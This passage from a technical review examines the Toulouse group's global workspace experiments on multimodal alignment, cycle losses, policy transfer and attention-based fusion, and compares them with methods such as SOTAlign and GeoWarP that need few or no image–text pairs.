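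The group kept the matches for 20% of the training data, about 22,700 photographs. The full workspace model placed a correct caption among its top five for 65.1% of photographs, compared with 62.5% for the contrastive-only model. The difference is several times the reported error margins of 0.3 and 0.5 points. The group used fixed loss weights here, so the full model had no advantage from tuning.

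But the models differed in both their losses and the data they learned from. The full workspace model had three extra losses, and two of them let it also learn from the 80% of the data whose matches were hidden. The contrastive-only model never used that data. The gain could come from the losses, the data or both, and training a model with all four losses on only the other 20% would have separated these effects. The group also tested only one proportion of pairs, so the experiment shows that the method can help with real photographs but not how many pairs it saves.

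In a second test, the group trained both models on all the COCO pairs, then trained a linear classifier to recognise the 1,000 ImageNet categories from the workspace vectors. The full workspace model reached 55.7% accuracy and the contrastive-only model 50.3%. Both models had the same photographs and captions, so the difference is probably due to their losses.

Devillers and colleagues call this a test outside the training domain. The images are outside the workspace's training domain, but ResNet-50 had already trained on ImageNet, so the vectors entering the workspace already contained information about ImageNet's categories. The test measures how much of that information survives the workspace encoder. Unlike the alignment loss, the demi-cycle loss rewards an encoder for preserving it, because the decoder has to rebuild the ResNet-50 vector. The result therefore supports the extra losses,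 but it is weak evidence of how the model would handle kinds of images that its vision module has never seen.

### Other methods that need few pairs or none

Since the first Toulouse paper, several groups have tried to connect frozen vision and text encoders with little paired data. Most of their methods learn only alignment and have no decoders for translating an image into a text vector, so their reductions in paired data are not directly comparable with those on Simple Shapes. They do show what is possible with natural images and stronger encoders.

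Gröger, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *With Limited Data for Multimodal Alignment, Let the STRUCTURE Guide You*, aligned image and text encoders using 80,000 COCO pairs, less than 1% of the number usually needed. They added a loss that keeps each item's neighbours in the original latent space close to it in the shared space. They also connected the encoders at the layers where their representations were most similar. With a linear connection, the two changes together raised accuracy on ImageNet from 9.9% to 24.7%, without training on its categories. Like the demi-cycle loss, this method preserves what the encoders have already learned, but it needs no decoder.

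*Learning Shared Representations from Unpaired Data* (2025) introduced SUE, which learns almost entirely from unpaired data, with very few pairs. *SOTAlign* (Roschmann, Krzakala and colleagues, 2026) later outperformed it on three datasets. SOTAlign is the closest of these methods to the Toulouse setting, since it also combines a small set of pairs with a large unpaired collection. It first fits a linear map to the pairs. It then uses this rough map to estimate which unpaired images and texts belong together, and trains the final connecting layers to match those estimates.

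With 10,000 pairs and a million unpaired images and texts, SOTAlign ranked a correct COCO caption first for 34.1% of photographs, compared with 27.4% for a model trained on the pairs alone. Overall, it needed about a quarter as many pairs for the same performance. This saving is close to the lower end of the Toulouse range, on much harder data, which makes a saving of that size more plausible for photographs, although the technique is different. The gains continued up to 500,000 unpaired samples, ten times the number at which they flattened on Simple Shapes, but the method failed with only 100 pairs.

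In the Toulouse experiments, the unpaired images and texts came from the same scenes, which gave the models an advantage. Roschmann and colleagues removed it by taking the unpaired images and texts from different datasets, and SOTAlign still beat the model trained only on pairs. The improvement was larger when the unpaired data resembled the pairs, and close to zero when they replaced it with random vectors. Performance also closely followed how often the two encoders already placed the same items near each other. The researchers class ResNet-50 among the weaker encoders they tried, so the Toulouse model might do better on COCO with a newer vision module.

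Other researchers have used no pairs at all. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, showed that one can often match image and text vectors by comparing the distances within each set. Roschmann and colleagues note that this procedure could handle only a few hundred samples. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) introduced a simpler method, GeoWarP, which alternates between guessing matches and rotating one space to fit the other. It often works even when the images and texts come from different datasets, and works best when the two spaces have similar shapes.

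These results are compatible with the argument that cycle losses can't determine the correct translation without pairs. The zero-pair methods instead use the distances between items, and natural data are irregular enough for those distances to identify many matches. In Simple Shapes, swapping left and right leaves the distances between scenes unchanged, so such a method couldn't tell the correct translation from its mirror image.

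GeoWarP is also unreliable when it has only one encoder of each kind. In *From Pairwise to Collective*, Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026) ran it on 21 combinations of vision and text encoders with five seeds each, and it failed in 68 of 105 runs. They then pooled seven vision encoders into one space and three text encoders into another. Aligning the two spaces succeeded in every run, although the images and texts came from separate halves of COCO, so no image's caption was among the texts. On one combination of encoders, the result was as good as a simple map fitted to 200 to 500 true pairs.

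More pairs still helped. A map fitted to 41,391 pairs ranked the right caption first for 36% of photographs from another dataset, compared with 22% for the pooled method. On radiology images and on molecules, where matched data are harder to collect, the pooled method did no better than chance. These wrong alignments scored higher on its objective than the ones fitted to true pairs, so a longer search would not have found the correct alignment.

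## What broadcast adds to alignment

The Toulouse group argues that training for broadcast makes the encoders keep details that alignment alone would let them drop. Devillers and colleagues expected a workspace trained for broadcast to represent the union of two modalities, whereas alignment alone captures their intersection. They left testing this prediction to later studies.

### What alignment can discard

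Thoreau, Levillain and Derksen (2025), in *Can multimodal representation learning by alignment preserve modality-specific information?*, proved that alignment can make an encoder lose information in a simple linear case. Their example is a forest seen by two satellites. Radar data predict tree height, while optical data predict leaf chlorophyll but predict height poorly. The optical encoder is already the best possible one for chlorophyll. The radar encoder has to predict height and also match the optical representation. If one radar encoder were the best possible at both tasks, the optical data would have to predict height well, which contradicts the assumption. The radar encoder therefore loses some information about height when it aligns with the optical one.

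Thoreau and colleagues saw the same trade-off in small non-linear networks trained on synthetic images. One modality showed an object's shape and texture, and the other showed its shape and colour. Networks with closer alignment made worse predictions on the training data, although the difference was not significant at low alignment weights. On real radar and optical data, alignment did not affect how accurately a network recognised tree species, perhaps because the radar data added nothing to the optical data.

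The proof treats alignment as predicting one vector from the other, but CLIP uses a different loss. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aligning Multimodal Representations through an Information Bottleneck* that CLIP's type of loss rewards encoders for keeping what two modalities share and sets no condition on the rest. For example, the image encoder can still distinguish photographs of a yellow and a brown Labrador that have the same caption. Information that only one modality has may therefore survive alignment, but the loss doesn't ensure that it does.

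Training the workspace to translate pictures into text doesn't protect details found only in the pictures, because translation needs only what the text contains. The demi-cycle loss, which trains the workspace to reconstruct each input in its own modality, does protect them, but it conflicts with perfect alignment. Suppose pictures of two Labradors of different colours share a caption that doesn't mention colour. If both pictures had exactly the same workspace vector as the caption, no decoder could recover the colour of either dog. A workspace can therefore hold all the information from two such modalities only if it aligns them imperfectly. The full workspace model can compromise between the two losses because its alignment loss usually has a low weight and compares only the directions of vectors.

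### Classifying shapes

Devillers and colleagues compared three models trained on all 500,000 Simple Shapes pairs, so using the cycle losses added no data. They trained a linear classifier on the workspace vectors to distinguish eggs, triangles and diamonds, then tested it on 1,000 new samples.

They also tried zero-shot classification, which needs no classifier. For each shape, they combined 100 sentences into one prototype vector, changing only the shape's name from one shape to the next. They then assigned each picture to the nearest prototype. They built the prototypes in two ways, averaging the sentences either before or after the workspace encoder.

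| Model | Linear, images | Linear, text | Zero-shot, averaged before | Zero-shot, averaged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full workspace | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.848 | 0.986 |
| Without cycle losses | 0.990 | 0.992 | 0.740 | 0.975 |
| Contrastive-only | 0.896 | 0.918 | 0.595 | 0.872 |

Most of the improvement comes from translation. Adding it to alignment raised linear accuracy on images by 9.4 percentage points, and the two cycle losses added another 0.9. That last gain is small and comes from a single training run, so it is weak evidence on its own. The cycle losses helped more in the harder zero-shot test, where translation added nearly 15 points and the cycle losses added almost 11 more.

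These results support training with decoders, but they don't show that decoding preserves information specific to one modality. Every sentence names the shape, so both modalities contain that information, yet the contrastive-only model still made it harder to read from its representations. This is probably because colour, position and size are usually enough to match a picture to its sentence within a batch, so contrastive training does little to make the model represent shape clearly. The translation loss also benefited from the labels used to train the text module, because learning to produce that module's latent vectors from pictures indirectly trains a network to recognise shapes.

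The ImageNet comparison comes closer to testing the group's prediction, since captions often leave out the details that separate ImageNet's categories. A direct test would omit one attribute, such as colour, from the descriptions and then try to read it from the workspace vectors of images.

### Finding the odd one out

In the group's second task, a classifier must pick the odd one out of three pictures. Two share at least one attribute, such as size or colour, and the third differs from both in every attribute. Devillers and colleagues froze the workspace encoders and trained the classifier, a small network, on the three workspace vectors, using only images. They then tested it on three descriptions, and on two descriptions with one image.

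On images, all the models pretrained with about 10,000 or more image–text pairs beat an encoder and classifier trained specifically for the task, so pretraining with language had helped with a purely visual problem. When descriptions replaced the images, only the models with aligned workspaces kept performing well. The others' accuracy dropped sharply but stayed above chance, which was one in three. Devillers and colleagues suspect that the classifier had partly learned to choose the vector farthest from the other two, a rule that can work even in an unaligned space.

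All four models in this comparison had learned translation but differed in whether they also had alignment and cycle losses. The comparison therefore shows what alignment adds to a model with working decoders. Finding out what decoders add to alignment would require a contrastive-only model. The result does show that decoders are not enough for transfer between modalities.

### Carrying a policy from one modality to another

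The 2024 reinforcement-learning study by Maytié and colleagues includes the missing comparison. The researchers trained a workspace, froze it, and trained a policy (a rule for choosing actions from observations) on the workspace vectors of one modality. They then gave the policy the other modality with no further training.

In the Simple Shapes task, the agent moves a shape one pixel at a time, or turns it by about six degrees, until the shape is in the centre and pointing upwards. At every step, the agent loses reward in proportion to the remaining distance and angle. In Factory, a robot has to reach a table. This version of Factory uses the robot's own camera, so an image may not show the table, but the attribute vector always gives the table's position.

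The researchers trained each workspace on either all the pairs or a fraction of them, which was a quarter in Factory and one in a hundred in Simple Shapes. They compared the full workspace model with a version without cycle losses, the contrastive-only model and AVAE, an earlier method that aligns the latent spaces of two autoencoders. They trained every policy with five random seeds.

Only the full workspace model transferred in all four settings, and it did so in both directions with almost no loss of reward. AVAE transferred in only one setting, Simple Shapes with all the pairs, and the other two models transferred in none. Maytié and colleagues repeated the Simple Shapes experiment with a second learning algorithm and found much the same pattern.

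The best evidence for broadcast comes from policies trained and tested on the same kind of input. With all the pairs available, these policies did poorly when they used the contrastive-only model, but with the version without cycle losses they did about as well as a policy trained directly on attribute vectors. The two models had the same networks and data, and neither had a cycle loss. The main difference was the translation loss, although the researchers also lowered the alignment weight from 1 to 0.1. In Factory, policies that received images through the full workspace beat policies that used the vision module's latent vectors, probably because the workspace encoder had learned to emphasize the attributes that matter for the task.

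Translation and alignment together did not produce transfer between modalities. Adding the cycle losses did, and with all the pairs available, this required no additional data. The study removes both cycle losses at once, so it doesn't show whether demi-cycles or full cycles are responsible. The five seeds apply only to policy training, so they show how much the policies vary on a given workspace, but not how much the workspaces themselves would vary.

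This failure is hard to reconcile with the odd-one-out task, in which a model with the same two losses did transfer. The study concludes in its summary that purely supervised training is sufficient for Simple Shapes when pairs are plentiful, although it also reports that the model trained this way failed to transfer there. The conclusion holds only for policies that stay within one modality.

The two tasks may tolerate different amounts of misalignment. An odd-one-out classifier makes one choice among three, and a small shift in the vectors often leaves its answer unchanged. A policy has to choose many actions in a row, because the episode ends only when it reaches the goal, and every wasted step reduces its reward.

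A shift could come from how the losses train the decoders. Without demi-cycles, the image decoder trains only on vectors from the attribute encoder, and the attribute decoder only on vectors from the image encoder. Only the alignment loss ties the two sets of vectors together, and it ignores their lengths. With demi-cycles, each decoder receives vectors from both encoders and must produce the same output for a matched pair. This could push the encoders to match in length as well as direction. This explanation is a guess, but comparing the lengths of matched vectors in the two models would test it.

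### Learning inside the workspace

In *Multimodal Dreaming*, Maytié and colleagues combined the workspace with a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action. An agent with a world model can practise in simulated episodes, so it needs less experience of the real environment. Dreamer is the best-known system of this kind. The Toulouse version, GW-Dreamer, predicts the next workspace vector, the reward and whether the episode has ended.

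The workspace in this study merges images and attributes into one vector, giving each a weight of one half. A new fusion loss trains the decoders to rebuild each module's latent vector from a mixture of the two. The researchers measured how many steps in the Simple Shapes environment each system needed to reach 75% of the best reward any system achieved. PPO in the table is a standard learning algorithm without a world model.

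| System | Input | World model | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GW-Dreamer | Workspace vector | Yes | 20,000 |
| Dreamer | Images and attributes | Yes | About 200,000 |
| VAE-Dreamer | Both modules' latent vectors | Yes | About 200,000 |
| GW-PPO | Workspace vector | No | 200,000 |
| VAE-PPO | Both modules' latent vectors | No | 400,000 |
| PPO | Images | No | Almost 1,000,000 |

VAE-Dreamer is the most informative comparison because it uses the same frozen modules as GW-Dreamer and places their latent vectors side by side. The tenfold saving must therefore come from something about the workspace other than its use of compressed inputs. It could come from broadcast, alignment, or the size of the input, since the workspace has 10 numbers and the two latent vectors together have 20. The study has no contrastive-only version that could separate these explanations.

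The researchers then removed either the images or the attributes from the trained systems. GW-Dreamer and GW-PPO stayed above the 75% mark, while the performance of the other systems that used both inputs collapsed. This robustness would help a robot with a broken sensor, but the test favoured the workspace. The researchers told the system which input was missing by setting the remaining modality's weight to 1. The workspace had also been trained to encode one modality at a time, whereas the other policies had always received both.

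GW-Dreamer's final reward was slightly lower than Dreamer's, and Maytié and colleagues tested it in only one simple environment. The 20,000 steps also exclude the randomly sampled scenes on which the researchers first trained the workspace. In a harder environment, random sampling might miss states that an agent rarely reaches by chance, and collecting better data would require more resources. The error bands on the learning curves show variation within a sliding window of ten returns, so they don't show how much the tenfold figure would vary between training runs.

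### Choosing which modality to trust

Equal weights are a poor choice when one input is noisy. Bertin-Johannet and colleagues added an attention mechanism that chooses the weights for each example. Let gᵢ be the workspace vector from modality i. The mechanism works in four steps:

1. Average the vectors and apply the tanh function, which limits every number to between −1 and 1. This gives a provisional workspace vector, z₀.
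2. Score each modality by sᵢ = (K gᵢ) · (Q z₀), where K and Q are learned matrices.
3. Turn the scores into positive weights that add up to 1: αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ).
4. Compute the final workspace vector, z = tanh(Σᵢ αᵢ gᵢ).

The researchers first trained the workspace on clean data with random weights and froze it. They then trained classifiers on clean workspace vectors and froze those too. Finally, they corrupted two of the three Simple Shapes modalities and trained the attention mechanism. Because the workspace and classifiers were frozen, any later improvement in accuracy had to come from the choice of weights.

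On Simple Shapes, this last stage trained 4,544 parameters, compared with 92,578 for DynMM and 113,340 for GMU, two earlier methods for combining modalities. The attention system performed well at the noise levels it had trained on and beat both methods at most other levels. However, its classifiers have another 64,220 learned parameters, and the frozen part of the model has about 100,600 more than the frozen parts of the other two, presumably because it contains the workspace. The whole system is therefore no smaller than the others, but adapting it to a new kind of noise requires training far fewer parameters.

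The mechanism also adapts more broadly. Bertin-Johannet and colleagues trained it on one of five classification tasks, such as naming the colour, and tested it on the other four. Its improvement over random weights was as large on the new tasks as on the original one, while DynMM and GMU transferred poorly. Accuracy fell by less than 5% in another test, where a modality that was always noisy during training could be the only clean one afterwards. The mechanism also worked with a third modality that was absent from training, because K is the same for every modality and needs no new parameters.

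The researchers credit this last result to the shared K and to a workspace trained for broadcast. A shared K requires different modalities to have similar representations in the workspace. Alignment provides that similarity, so a contrastive-only workspace might do as well. The researchers cited the comparison of losses by Devillers and colleagues instead of repeating it. Their own experiments show that learned weights are better than random ones, but do not measure how much broadcast contributes.

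### Reading answers from a decoder

In the tests described so far, a classifier or policy takes the workspace vector directly as input, and the decoders are not used after training. In two of the group's other experiments, the results come from a decoder, which is closer to broadcast as the theory describes it.

In *Sensorimotor Affordances in a Global Latent Workspace*, Kuske and VanRullen (2025) trained a workspace to link vision and movement, using most of the 850,000 pairs of images and actions they had recorded from an agent playing Obstacle Tower, a three-dimensional puzzle game. When they gave it an image and decoded the result as a movement, the movement matched the agent's action 74% of the time. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how often the most common action would have been right. They also decoded movements into images. The agent's exact actions gave blurry images,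 but slightly altered actions gave richer scenes, with open space ahead for moving forwards and walls for moving backwards. Their only comparison was with an image autoencoder, so this study doesn't isolate the effect of broadcast either.

The other experiment used MM-IMDb, a dataset of films with posters, plot summaries and labels from 23 genres. Bertin-Johannet and colleagues made the genre labels a third modality during workspace training. At test time, the model received only the poster and summary, and the label decoder produced the genres. They added no corruption and trained the attention mechanism together with the workspace. They scored the results by macro-F1, which penalizes both missed and false genres and weights every genre equally.

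Using features from BLIP-2, a vision–language model, the system scored 65.3 with learned weights and 60.4 with random ones. The gain of almost five points is good evidence that attention helps, although fixed equal weights would have been a stricter baseline than random ones. CoMM, a rival method for learning shared representations, scored 58.4 with a linear classifier on the same features and 62.0 after further training on the task.

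The labels make the comparison with CoMM uneven, as Bertin-Johannet and colleagues acknowledge. Translating a poster and summary into genre labels is ordinary supervised classification, so the workspace was trained on the test task while learning its representation, whereas CoMM learned its representation without labels. Even with this advantage, the workspace scored 53.5 with CLIP features, below the 54.6 that CoMM reached with a linear classifier. Using BLIP-2 and CLIP features also departs from the original aim of learning from few matched pairs, because both models had already learned from large collections of matched images and text.
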